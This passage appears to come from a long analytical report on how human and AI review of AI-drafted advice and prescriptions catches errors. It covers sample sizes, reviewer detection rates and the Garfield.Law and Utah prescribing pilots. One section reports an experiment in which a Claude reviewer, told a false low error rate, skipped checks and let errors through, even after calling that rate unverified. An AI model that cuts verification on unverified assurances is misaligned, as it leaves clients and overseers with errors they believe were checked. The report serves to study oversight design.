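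Green proposes that an agency that wants to use an algorithm should have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency was allowed to go ahead. Green was writing about governments, which can be required to hold such a review. A regulator would have to impose something similar on a private brokerage.

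### What a named signer adds

The best reply to both critics is that removing the signer may leave clients with nobody to hold to account. A patient can complain to a medical board about a doctor, but not about a list of codes. The drafting tool has no professional licence that a board could revoke, and its vendor may have disclaimed liability in the contract.

The California lawsuit partly supports this reply. The surviving claims depended on the plans' promise, and California's requirement, that a medical professional would decide. Without those, the patients would have had a much weaker case against having software decide. Their case is also against two Cigna companies rather than the doctors who signed the denials, so the blame does not fall only on the doctors.

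A sign-off requirement can also give firms a reason to limit their use of bad tools. If each denial needs a real review costing $200, an insurer has no financial reason to deny a claim worth $135. The expense discourages bulk denials of small claims even if the reviewing doctor catches no errors. But the insurer also ends up paying some claims it could properly refuse, which raises costs for everyone in the plan. Drozd acknowledged a version of this trade-off when he observed that Californians can no longer accept decisions made without a licensed professional in exchange for a lower premium.

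Both advantages disappear if the firm can meet the requirement with a click. The reply therefore supports holding the firm liable for inadequate review more than it supports requiring a signature. Liability has limits too, since the threat of court sanctions has not stopped lawyers from signing filings with invented citations. Elish's objection also still applies if a regulator punishes the adviser without asking who set the target of 200 emails.

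### Which of these claims evidence could settle

Experiments on doctors support Green's doubts about many common oversight arrangements, but they do not show that oversight always fails. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI when they used it in a process designed around their strengths. A firm can find out which result its own process resembles by measuring the share of errors its reviewers catch.

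Researchers could also partly test Elish's claim about blame by taking a large set of AI-related failures and comparing who chose the tool, who set the workload and who was punished. Fines on lawyers would be a good place to start, because courts publish the penalties and often describe who did what.

Less is known about whether oversight rules encourage firms to adopt worse tools or to limit them. Researchers could study this by comparing the new state laws, which differ in strictness and took effect at different times, Washington's in June 2026 and Alabama's in October. If requiring a doctor's independent judgement works better than banning AI as the sole basis for a denial, denials should fall in states with the stricter rule, or fewer should be overturned on appeal. The comparison would need care, since insurers may change other practices at the same time and many patients never appeal.

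Evidence can't settle whether it is fair to hold a doctor responsible for a list that the doctor did not write and cannot change, so people who agree on every detection rate may still disagree about it.

Much of the factual evidence about Cigna may already be in the nearly 2.1 million pages of documents the company has handed over in the California case. The most useful number would be how many flagged claims its medical directors declined to deny. If that number is close to zero and outside reviewers find that even a few percent of the flags were wrong, the sign-off added almost nothing. The public may never learn the number if the case settles before trial.

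## What checking a sample can and cannot detect

A firm can have someone recheck a random sample of its approved drafts to estimate how many errors get past its sign-off, before any client sues. How much the firm learns depends on how many drafts the reviewer reads and how many errors they miss, and the number of drafts needed is surprisingly large.

### How many drafts a reviewer has to read

Suppose a share p of a firm's drafts is wrong and a reviewer reads n drafts picked at random. Each draft is correct with probability 1 − p, so all n are correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The sample therefore contains at least one wrong draft with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

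If 1% of drafts are wrong, a sample of 100 has only a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong draft. For a 95% chance of finding one, the reviewer has to read 299. Dividing three by the error rate closely approximates this number, giving 300 here.

The reviewer also has to notice the error. If the reviewer notices an error with probability s, each draft leads to a discovery with probability s × p, which replaces p in the formula. The doctors who checked AI-drafted replies to patients corrected about a third of the planted errors. At s = 0.3, the reviewer needs to check 998 drafts instead of 299.

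| Share of drafts that are wrong | Drafts needed if the reviewer catches every error | If the reviewer catches 50% | If the reviewer catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 9,985 |

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses the same calculation to plan how many records of AI tests people should read, and notes that ruling out very low error rates is practically impossible without an enormous sample. That limit is tolerable if the rare error is a wrong branch address, but not if it is mistaking a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug. If one reply in 10,000 made that mistake, a reviewer who catches 30% of such errors would have to read about 100,000 replies for a 95% chance of finding one.

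The formula also requires a random sample. A supervisor who reads the first 200 emails of the month will miss a fault that began on the 20th, and one who reads everything from two advisers will miss a fault in a product that neither of them sells.

### One firm's month

Suppose a brokerage's tool writes 10,000 client emails a month, and 100 of them (1%) are wrong. Advisers send all the emails unchanged, and a supervisor later reads a random 200 (2%). On average, the sample contains two of the 100 wrong emails.

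A supervisor who never misses an error will still find no errors in about 13% of months (0.99²⁰⁰). One who catches 30% of errors will find none in about 55% of months (0.997²⁰⁰), and would report a clean sample each time although 100 clients had received wrong advice that month.

After a month in which the supervisor finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.5% if the supervisor catches every error in the sample, but only that it is below about 5% if the supervisor catches 30% of them. A 5% error rate would mean 500 wrong emails that month. Lowering the limit to 1% at the 30% catch rate would take five such months in a row.

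The firm could instead have someone check every email before it goes out. At the same 30% detection rate, this stops 30 of the 100 errors and lets 70 through. At four minutes an email, it takes 667 hours a month, compared with 13 hours for the sample.

The sample prevents none of the month's errors directly, so its value depends mainly on how often it exposes a fault in the tool. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors have a single cause, such as a fee table that the tool misreads, and the other 40 are unrelated. The supervisor with a 30% detection rate has about a 30% chance each month of finding one of the 60. If the firm then repairs the tool before the next month, it prevents about 520 errors on average in the first year, compared with 360 under full review without any repair.

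Full review can also reveal the fault, since reviewers would correct about 18 of the 60 cases in the first month. If the firm then repaired the tool, it would prevent about 820 errors in the year. But somebody has to collect the corrections, because if 300 advisers each fix their own emails, hardly any of them will see the same mistake twice, and the tool will keep making it.

If all 100 errors had different causes, checking the sample would prevent almost none of them. Reviewers would find fewer than one error a month, perhaps in time to warn the affected client.

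A firm can also misread the number of errors it finds. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, points out that institutions respond only to the errors they detect, while undetected errors grow with volume. If this brokerage checked every email and its overworked reviewers' detection rate fell from 30% to 10%, it would record 10 errors a month instead of 30. The firm could conclude that the tool had improved, even though the number of wrong emails reaching clients had risen from 70 to 90.

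### Picking the riskiest drafts

A supervisor who checks 200 emails can find more errors by choosing those most likely to be wrong. Suppose software ranks the brokerage's emails by risk, and the riskiest tenth contains 60 of the 100 errors. A sample drawn only from that tenth contains 12 errors on average instead of two. Even with a 30% detection rate, the chance of finding nothing drops from 55% to about 3%.

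However, the supervisor no longer reads any of the other 9,000 emails, which contain 40 errors. The recommendation to the client who was about to move into a retirement community would probably have ranked as low-risk, because it agreed with the profile form. If an update created a new fault in routine emails, the supervisor's results would not change.

The usual remedy is to keep part of the sample random. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends this for audits of AI-run research, so that auditors can track trends. But the random part can detect very little. If the supervisor checks 150 emails from the riskiest tenth and 50 from the rest each month, they will find a problem among the 50 in only about one month in 15.

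Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turned this mixture into a procedure that adjusts its own audit threshold. An AI gives each decision a confidence score. An expert audits every decision below the threshold and spot-checks a small random share of those above it. An error found in a spot check raises the threshold sharply because it represents many errors that nobody checked, about 50 in total if 2% of decisions are spot-checked. An error found below the threshold lowers the threshold slightly.

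The researchers proved that, if errors keep occurring at a steady rate, the share of errors that escapes auditing settles at the firm's target. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, though the firm then has to audit more. The result is useful because few firms know how good their scores are.

The guarantee is weak for the brokerage when errors are rare. With 2% spot checks and 100 errors in the first month, it would allow the share of errors that escape to differ from the target by more than 50 percentage points. Gibbs and colleagues offer another version for rare errors, which limits unaudited errors as a share of all decisions.

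They also assume that the auditor is always right. Suppose the brokerage sets a target of 10%, so that auditors read 90% of the wrong emails. If they catch 30% of those, 73% of the wrong emails still reach clients. The procedure would also count each wrong email the auditors miss as a sound one and adjust the threshold accordingly.

### Starting the count again

Clean samples are evidence only about the tool that wrote those drafts. If the vendor replaces the model or the firm rewrites the prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), the error rate can rise or fall, and the count of clean drafts restarts at zero. The brokerage's supervisor needs five months to read 998 emails, so if the vendor updates the model every quarter, the supervisor will never finish the count.

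A firm doesn't need to discard all the earlier evidence after a trivial change, such as a new closing line, but it can seldom be sure in advance that a change is trivial. A sensible precaution is to keep a few hundred test cases with known answers and run them through each new version before advisers use it. These tests will catch old faults that return but miss new kinds of fault that no test case covers, so the firm should also read more emails than usual in the first weeks after a change.

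### Measuring the reviewer with seeded errors

All these calculations depend on s, which a firm can't learn from its ordinary records. It can measure s by planting errors in copies of real drafts. The system blocks these copies from going out, whatever the reviewer decides.

US airports do this with X-ray screeners. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of guns and explosives onto scans of real bags, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) mentions a similar rule for US clinical laboratories, which face sanctions if they don't process samples whose contents the regulator knows but they don't.

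The airport programme also shows the limits of such a test. From 2009 to 2014, airports did not submit complete results, partly because of incompatible software. The TSA later concluded that the images kept screeners vigilant but were little use for designing training, because the system inserts them at random. A separate programme, in which people tried to carry forbidden items through checkpoints, produced pass rates that were probably too high.

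Seeded errors can overstate the detection rate if reviewers suspect a test and take more care, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns. Seeding many errors can itself raise that suspicion. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* recommends about 100 known cases, enough to measure a detection rate of 30% to within about nine percentage points. But if the brokerage's supervisor reads 200 emails a month and the firm adds 100 faulty ones, a third of the emails will be seeded and the supervisor will suspect a test. Adding two a month would be realistic, but reaching 100 would take more than four years. A firm with many reviewers can combine their results, but it then won't know which reviewers miss the most.

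The kind of error affects detection even more. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on scientific papers with planted errors and found that most caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones. One system, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, caught 53% of the numerical errors in astrophysics papers but only 9% of the citation errors. A firm that tested this system only with wrong numbers would greatly overrate it. The firm should plant the kinds of errors that would hurt clients, including omissions, such as an email that doesn't account for a planned house purchase recorded in the adviser's notes.

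Once a firm knows s, it can correct its estimate of the error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a formula from 1978, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to AI systems that grade other AI systems' work, and it applies equally to human reviewers:

True error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (detection rate + specificity − 1)

Specificity is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer correctly leaves alone. If a second person checks every flag and removes the false alarms, specificity is 1, and the firm can calculate the corrected error rate by dividing the flagged share by the detection rate, s. For example, if the supervisor finds three wrong emails in 200, or 1.5%, and the detection rate is 30%, the corrected error rate is 5%.

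If nobody confirms the flags and the supervisor wrongly flags 1% of sound emails, the same three flags imply an error rate of only 1.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the reviewer is weak, because the firm is then dividing by a small number. Even if the flags are all correct and s is exactly 30%, chance means that three flags in 200 emails are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

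The formula doesn't help when a sample has no findings, since zero divided by 0.3 is still zero. After a month with no findings, the brokerage should report the upper limit of about 5% and give no estimate. It can't calculate that limit if it has never measured s. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI checker in live use that recognised only about a fifth of the problem patterns in other AI systems' work, and concludes that a near-zero flag rate is uninformative about the true rate.

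### Why better drafts may not mean fewer errors

So far s has been a fixed number, but reviewers decide how long to spend on each draft. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, modelled that decision. Lijo is an independent researcher who works on AI software and prepared the paper with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude. The model makes five assumptions:

1. A draft contains at most one error that matters.
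2. Checking is a steady search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of still not having found it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one.
3. Corrections are always right.
4. The reviewer chooses the checking time that minimises the total expected cost in minutes, including the cost of errors that escape.
5. The reviewer commits to that time and reads the whole draft, even after finding an error.

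In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair and 600 to sort out if it reaches the client. Catching one therefore saves 590 minutes. When the chance that the draft contains an undiscovered error falls to 5/590, or 0.85%, another minute of checking saves one minute on average. Below that chance, checking takes more time than it saves, so the reviewer stops.

The stopping point is the same whether the drafter began with errors in 20% of drafts or in 2%. A reviewer who knows the drafter's true error rate will therefore let errors through at 0.85% in both cases.

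| Drafts with an error | Checking time per draft | Detection rate | Drafts that reach the client with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 50 seconds | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

Above the threshold of 0.85%, a better drafting tool makes the work faster but no more accurate. Clients benefit only when the tool becomes so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. If the model is right, a low detection rate is also weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because the reviewer in the fourth row has a low rate despite behaving sensibly. A firm should therefore look at both how many errors reach clients and what share its reviewers catch.

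The fourth assumption is the hardest to accept for client advice. Most of the 600 minutes lost to a mistake fall on the client and the firm, while the adviser spends the time checking. If the adviser loses only an hour to a mistake, the threshold rises from 0.85% to 10%, and an adviser who considers only their own time will send drafts unread even if one in 20 is wrong. One purpose of personal liability is to close the gap between the adviser's loss and the total loss.

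The second assumption is also doubtful, because reading an email for longer won't reveal a house purchase that it doesn't mention. Lijo found that with other search patterns, the escape rate varies with the drafter. If reviewers stop at the first error, the rate falls slightly as the drafter gets worse, from 0.84% when 2% of drafts are wrong to 0.60% when 30% are. Nobody has yet tested the prediction of a constant escape rate on people.

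The model also gives an estimate of the loss from misplaced trust. A reviewer who believes that a drafter with a 10% error rate errs in only 1% of drafts will spend 50 seconds on each instead of 12 minutes, and 8.5% of drafts will reach clients with an error. The reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes a draft, but the total loss, including the harm from the extra errors, is about 33 minutes. Believing that the drafter is ten times worse than it is leads to a loss of only seven minutes, so in this model a reviewer who has to guess the error rate should guess high.

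Below the threshold, the reviewer should stop checking altogether. To justify stopping with 95% confidence, the firm needs 352 clean audits by an auditor who catches every error, or about 1,180 by one who catches 30% of errors.

### AI reviewers that received a false error rate

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was asked to check one-page briefs, each containing nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports, and could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

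In the main comparison, 12 of 40 drafts (30%) contained a seeded error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer caught every error. When the instructions gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. The false rate reduced detection to 25%, leaving a wrong figure in nine of the 40 briefs (22.5%).

Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so it was still as good at recognising errors. Lijo also added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified but still checked nothing. Errors remained in 17.5% of the briefs.

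A separate test that stated error rates truthfully only partly supported the model. The reviewer checked more when the error rate was higher, but it nearly always checked everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual change. Errors also did not escape at the constant rate the model predicts, because nine lookups covered every figure, so no error could be missed.

This was a small study of one AI model that received explicit costs, and it provides no direct evidence about human reviewers. It does suggest that a firm using an AI checker should tell the checker to verify every figure and leave the vendor's accuracy claims out of its instructions.

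Checking can be wasteful, as in Lijo's last test. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. In 20 of these, having Sonnet check Haiku's draft cost more than twice as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and Sonnet corrected nothing.

### Errors that the drafter and the checker share

An AI checker can read all 10,000 of the brokerage's emails before they go out, so it is an obvious choice for a first pass. If it catches 70 of the 100 errors and a human reviewer catches 30% of the rest, 21 reach clients. But 30% is the reviewer's catch rate across all errors, and it may be lower for the ones the AI missed. If those are harder to spot and the reviewer catches only 10% of them, 27 reach clients.

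The same problem arises between two AIs. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this to be especially true of accurate models and those from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied a panel of ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between two judges' errors, where 0 would mean that they erred independently. With this correlation, the ten judges together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

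Buying the checker from a different vendor should help somewhat, but it won't fully solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge and found that they made mistakes in the same places, even across vendors.

Combining AI checkers can catch more errors than the best one catches alone, but the combination can still miss omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak did not count false alarms, so the combined systems might also raise far more of them than a person could review.

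A checker is also likely to miss what a drafting tool leaves out of client advice if both rely on the same outdated profile form, even if the two were trained differently. A checker with access to the call notes is more likely to catch a client's planned move than a more capable one that has only the form.

Human reviewers therefore need to read some of the drafts that the AI has passed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US programme that helps people on low incomes buy food. When reviewers looked only at cases the AI had flagged, 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors if the AI flagged every detectable error, and 17 if it flagged 60% of them. When reviewers also did ordinary reviews of other cases, the numbers were 27 and 25, so the results depended less on how many errors the AI flagged.

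### What regulators ask of a sample

Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), has published unusually specific guidance on sampling automated advice. Its Regulatory Guide 255, ASIC's *Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (2016), covers advice that software gives without the direct involvement of a human adviser, and asks firms that combine the two to consider it as well. ASIC expects firms to do the following:

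- have a suitably qualified person review a sample of the advice for compliance with the law, using judgement rather than treating it as a "tick-a-box" exercise;
- review advice frequently at first, and with heightened scrutiny after any change to the algorithm;
- include random reviews;
- stop giving advice if they find an error in the algorithm that is likely to cause clients a loss or break the law, until they have repaired it;
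- identify and contact clients who received inappropriate advice, and compensate those who lost money.

These expectations fit the arithmetic well. Random reviews can find errors that sampling by risk misses, extra scrutiny is needed after a change because the count restarts, and compensation helps clients who received bad advice before the sample could prevent it. But ASIC wrote the guide in 2016 with rule-based software in mind, and asks for decision trees where relevant. Such software normally gives the same answer for the same facts, but a language model may not, so passing a test case once is weaker evidence that the model will get it right next time.

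ASIC sets no sample size or minimum detection rate. It lets the extent of testing depend on the nature, scale and complexity of the business. FINRA's rules on correspondence and its proposal for mass messages set no number either. A fixed percentage would be a poor rule because it yields few emails to check when the total is small. A 2% sample is 200 emails out of 10,000 but only ten out of 500.

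A regulator could instead ask each firm what error rate it wants to detect, how quickly, and what share of deliberately planted errors its reviewers caught. The answers determine the sample size. If the brokerage wanted a 95% chance of detecting a 1% error rate within a month, its supervisor would have to read about 1,000 emails, five times as many as now.

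## A law firm and a prescribing service that loosen human checks in stages

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law in May 2025 as its first purely AI-based law firm. In October 2026, Utah let Nolla Health begin issuing acne prescriptions with AI. Both services started with a human checking everything and plan to move to checking a sample. Sampling arithmetic suggests that their early checks can rule out only fairly high error rates, so much of the protection has to come from limits on what the AI may do.

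### Garfield.Law and the £2 letter

Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how it handles a debt:

1. The client uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract.
2. The system advises whether there is a claim, checks that it is not too old to bring, and looks up company records to see if the debtor is solvent.
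3. It drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. The letter makes clear that Garfield is an AI.
4. If the debtor replies, it drafts a response.
5. It can then issue a court claim, and prepare the documents and written argument for a trial.

The client, who knows the facts, must approve each step. A plumber, for example, will notice if a letter demands money that the customer has already paid. This approval does not count as a professional sign-off, because the client has no licence.

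The SRA also barred the system from proposing case law, because language models invent citations. Named solicitors at the firm are accountable for all the system's outputs and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance.

Philip Young, the litigator who founded the firm with the physicist Daniel Long, told the Law Gazette in 2025 that he was checking every output himself. He accepted that this would not be viable if the service became popular. He planned to move to "risk-based sampling" once he was confident in the results.

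Garfield's prices made some loosening of human checks almost inevitable. If a solicitor's time costs £200 an hour, £7.50 pays for just over two minutes and £2 for 36 seconds. Garfield also earns fixed costs once a claim reaches court, but the price of its cheapest letters can't cover a careful reading.

Young would have to sample the claims that the system turned away as well as the letters. In England, a business normally has six years to sue over an unpaid invoice, but a part-payment by the debtor restarts that period. Suppose the system looks only at a seven-year-old invoice and advises the plumber that it is too late to sue, although the customer paid £200 towards it two years ago. The plumber doesn't know that the payment matters and gives up. A sample of letters would miss this error because no letter was written, and there is no opponent to object.

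In June 2026, Garfield's client won a trial over £7,000 in unpaid fees. The system had prepared the witness statements, disclosure and trial bundles, according to Bar & Bench's *In a first, AI law firm helps HR consultant win trial*. Australasian Lawyer's *AI law firm wins at trial in a claimed world first* (2026) reported that the other side had a solicitor and a barrister. These lawyers had every reason to look for faults in the documents, but one win is very little evidence of how often the system makes errors.

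*AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first* (Robbie, 2026) reported that no lawyer had overseen the pre-trial work. If so, Young was no longer checking every document. But the UK government's *Illustrative use cases for the Legal Services AI Growth Lab* describes the service as working under a regulated solicitor who remains fully accountable, with monitoring arrangements agreed with the SRA. Both accounts can be true if the solicitor now supervises the system rather than each document.

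### Utah's two prescribing pilots

Utah can temporarily waive specific rules for a company that wants to test AI. Its first prescribing pilot, with Doctronic, went live in January 2026 and covers renewals of existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label. The AI checks a prescription database for a more recent dose, asks about side effects, allergies and other medication, and then renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor.

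Nolla's AI makes a harder decision, because its patients are starting a treatment. Adults pay from $4.99 a month and upload photographs of their face, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI chooses from a set of preapproved topical treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's clinicians handle other medication and that patients have weekly check-ins.

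The stages for Doctronic come from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

| What physicians do | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Review every decision before it takes effect | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Review every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 500 or so patients |
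| Review a sample afterwards | 5–10% of renewals each month | A sample each week |

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes some early results. After about three months, Doctronic was still in its first phase and nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Where physicians disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at most. These results are encouraging, but physicians were authorising every renewal, so the absence of reported incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform without them. An error that the physician also missed would not have counted as a disagreement.

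### What Utah's thresholds can show

The table shows the highest error rate that would still be plausible, with 95% confidence, if the physicians found no errors during a stage. It counts each patient as one decision.

| Reviews without a finding | If physicians catch every error | If they catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, before issue) | 3% | 10% |
| 250 (Doctronic, before issue) | 1.2% | 4% |
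| 500 (Nolla, after issue) | 0.6% | 2% |
| 1,000 (Doctronic, after issue) | 0.3% | 1% |

The 30% figure comes from doctors checking replies to patients, and physicians may do better when checking prescriptions for a short list of creams. Utah could test this by planting errors in copies of old cases and having physicians review them. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch, so it has plenty of cases to use.

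A stage with no disagreements is also unlikely. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). If the true figure is 96%, physicians would agree with 100 recommendations in a row only about 2% of the time. Around four disagreements would be more likely, and four in 100 is compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 9%. Some of these disagreements would be preferences between two acceptable creams, so somebody has to decide which ones were errors.

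Agreement is also a poor measure of safety, because reviewers who approve everything without checking it would produce a perfect score. Doctronic's contract still lists the rate of agreement with physicians as one of its benchmarks, though it sets no target for it.

Doctronic's larger numbers are also weaker evidence than they look, because its list has more than 170 drugs, from vitamin D to the blood thinner apixaban. If five of the first 250 patients take a blood thinner and physicians find no errors in those five cases, that rules out only error rates above about 45% for blood thinners. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients, but Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a stricter rule, under which physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Dinsmore's version would be a much better safeguard, because it would test the risky classes as thoroughly as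 the harmless ones.

### When to loosen and when to tighten again

The move from approval before issue to review afterwards depends mainly on whether a late correction still helps. Nolla's physicians review the second stage's prescriptions daily, so a patient with the wrong cream might use it for a day or two before hearing from a doctor. For most acne creams, that is a small harm. With a 10% error rate, the worst case in the table, about 50 of the next 500 patients would get a wrong prescription. Physicians who caught 30% of the errors would find about 15, which would give the state good reason to stop. A hundred reviews is therefore a defensible threshold for this step, though it would not be for blood thinners.

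Moving to a sample requires much stronger evidence, because most of the remaining errors will never come to light. The sample must also be large enough to reveal a rise in the error rate. Suppose Doctronic renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 5% of them. If 1% of renewals are wrong and the physicians catch 30% of the errors they review, they will find at least one error in only about 14% of months. Even if the error rate rises to 5%, they will find none in nearly half of all months.

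The AI system can also change quickly. In its safety plan, Doctronic promises regular updates and "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes to train the AI. The company presents this as a safeguard, and it may well improve the system, but each substantial change restarts the count of clean reviews.

If the Doctronic pilot produces bad results, the state can demand a plan for fixing the problem, amend the safety plan in writing, or end the agreement at any time for any reason. But the agreement does not appear to specify what would send the pilot back to an earlier phase. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), requires every party to sign any amendment to the safety plan, so the state can't tighten the checks that way without the company's consent.

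In Garfield's case, neither the SRA's announcement nor Young's published account of his plan gives an error rate at which checking would loosen or tighten. Loosening checks "once confident" is a reasonable approach for a careful lawyer, but it leaves the decision to the person whose business needs the savings from less checking.

A simple rule, in the spirit of Australia's guidance on automated financial advice, would be to return to full review of the affected drug or type of claim after any serious error or major change to the model. Writing the rule down in advance matters because a company with thousands of customers and few doctors on its payroll will find it very expensive to bring back full review.

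### How much safety comes from the narrow scope

The ban on case law protects Garfield's clients from invented cases more reliably than a reviewer could, because it leaves no citations for a reviewer to miss. It also means that a client whose claim depends on a previous decision needs a lawyer.

A rough calculation shows how limiting the drugs a tool can prescribe might combine with physician review. Suppose an unrestricted tool would make 100 harmful errors in 10,000 decisions, and 60 of them would involve drugs outside a short, safe list. Limiting the tool to the list prevents those 60. A physician who catches 30% of errors stops 12 of the remaining 40, so 28 reach patients. Without the list, the same physician stops 30, and 70 reach patients. The real share of errors involving drugs outside the list is unknown, but even a list that prevented a third of all errors would prevent more of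 them than this physician would.

Some limits are much firmer than others. Ordinary software can block any drug that is not on the list, whatever the AI concludes. But Nolla's service also excludes severe acne, and Doctronic's must pass complex cases to a doctor. Those limits hold only if the AI recognises such cases. If it mistakes another rash for acne, the list restricts the patient to a fairly mild cream, but the mistake may go unnoticed.

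In Doctronic's early results, outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, but the state reported that hard stops prevent it from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. A patient who misleads the AI about side effects might still get a renewal they shouldn't have.

Pharmacists and patients can still catch errors after Doctronic's physicians stop reading every renewal. Doctronic must label its renewals as AI-generated, a pharmacist can send any of them to a doctor, and patients can ask for a human. Pharmacists are a particularly useful check because they may know the patient and don't work for Doctronic, but nobody has measured how often they catch these errors.

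The scope of these services tends to grow. The Utah Legislature's *Utah Statutes* (2024) requires these agreements to specify limits on how the company may use its AI, but the companies are already considering work beyond their current limits. Young has mentioned housing disrepair claims as a possible next step for Garfield. Nolla's medical adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. An infection can become dangerous in days, so handling 600 acne cases well would be almost no evidence that the company could safely check only a sample of its infection cases.

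### Who answers when nobody checks each case

The English and American schemes divide responsibility differently. Garfield's solicitors remain accountable for every letter, including the ones they no longer read. In the Doctronic pilot, Utah's licensing division agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the AI, though patients can still sue the company.

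Utah's arrangement avoids making that doctor what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but it also removes one reason for the doctor to look closely. The company's liability therefore matters more. Nolla's contract is stricter than the software contracts that leave doctors to carry the risk, because it bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's outputs.

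In November 2026, the state office published a draft law that would explicitly distinguish checking from sampling. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), "meaningful review" would require a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it. A review would not count if the clinician checked only a sample, checked afterwards, or had too many outputs to review or too little time.

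By that definition, both pilots end meaningful review after their first stage. The draft would still allow such services under a temporary agreement with the state, but it would treat whoever controls the AI as a health care provider whom patients can sue for malpractice. This seems like the right approach. A company that samples 5% of its prescriptions for review could no longer describe the rest as reviewed, and would be liable for the errors among them.

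### The medical board's objection and the access argument

The strongest professional opposition to the Doctronic pilot came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of it only after it launched. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

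The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that practising doctors had vetted the plan before launch, and that patients would still have to see a clinician regularly. The physician review answers the demand for an immediate suspension but not the board's main worry, which is about the later phases. The regular appointments are a better answer, if they are frequent enough to catch a treatment that has stopped working.

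In its proposal, Doctronic also describes normal care differently than the board does, stating that clinicians often renew prescriptions without interacting with the patient. If so, the AI, which asks about side effects and other drugs, may check many patients more thoroughly than their clinicians do now. The state could test this by having physicians handle some of the same requests as they usually would, then asking independent doctors to judge both sets of decisions without knowing which were the AI's.

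Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology about a separate problem. A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and Nolla's AI might count as a medical device that needs federal clearance. A careful schedule of human review would not settle whether it does.

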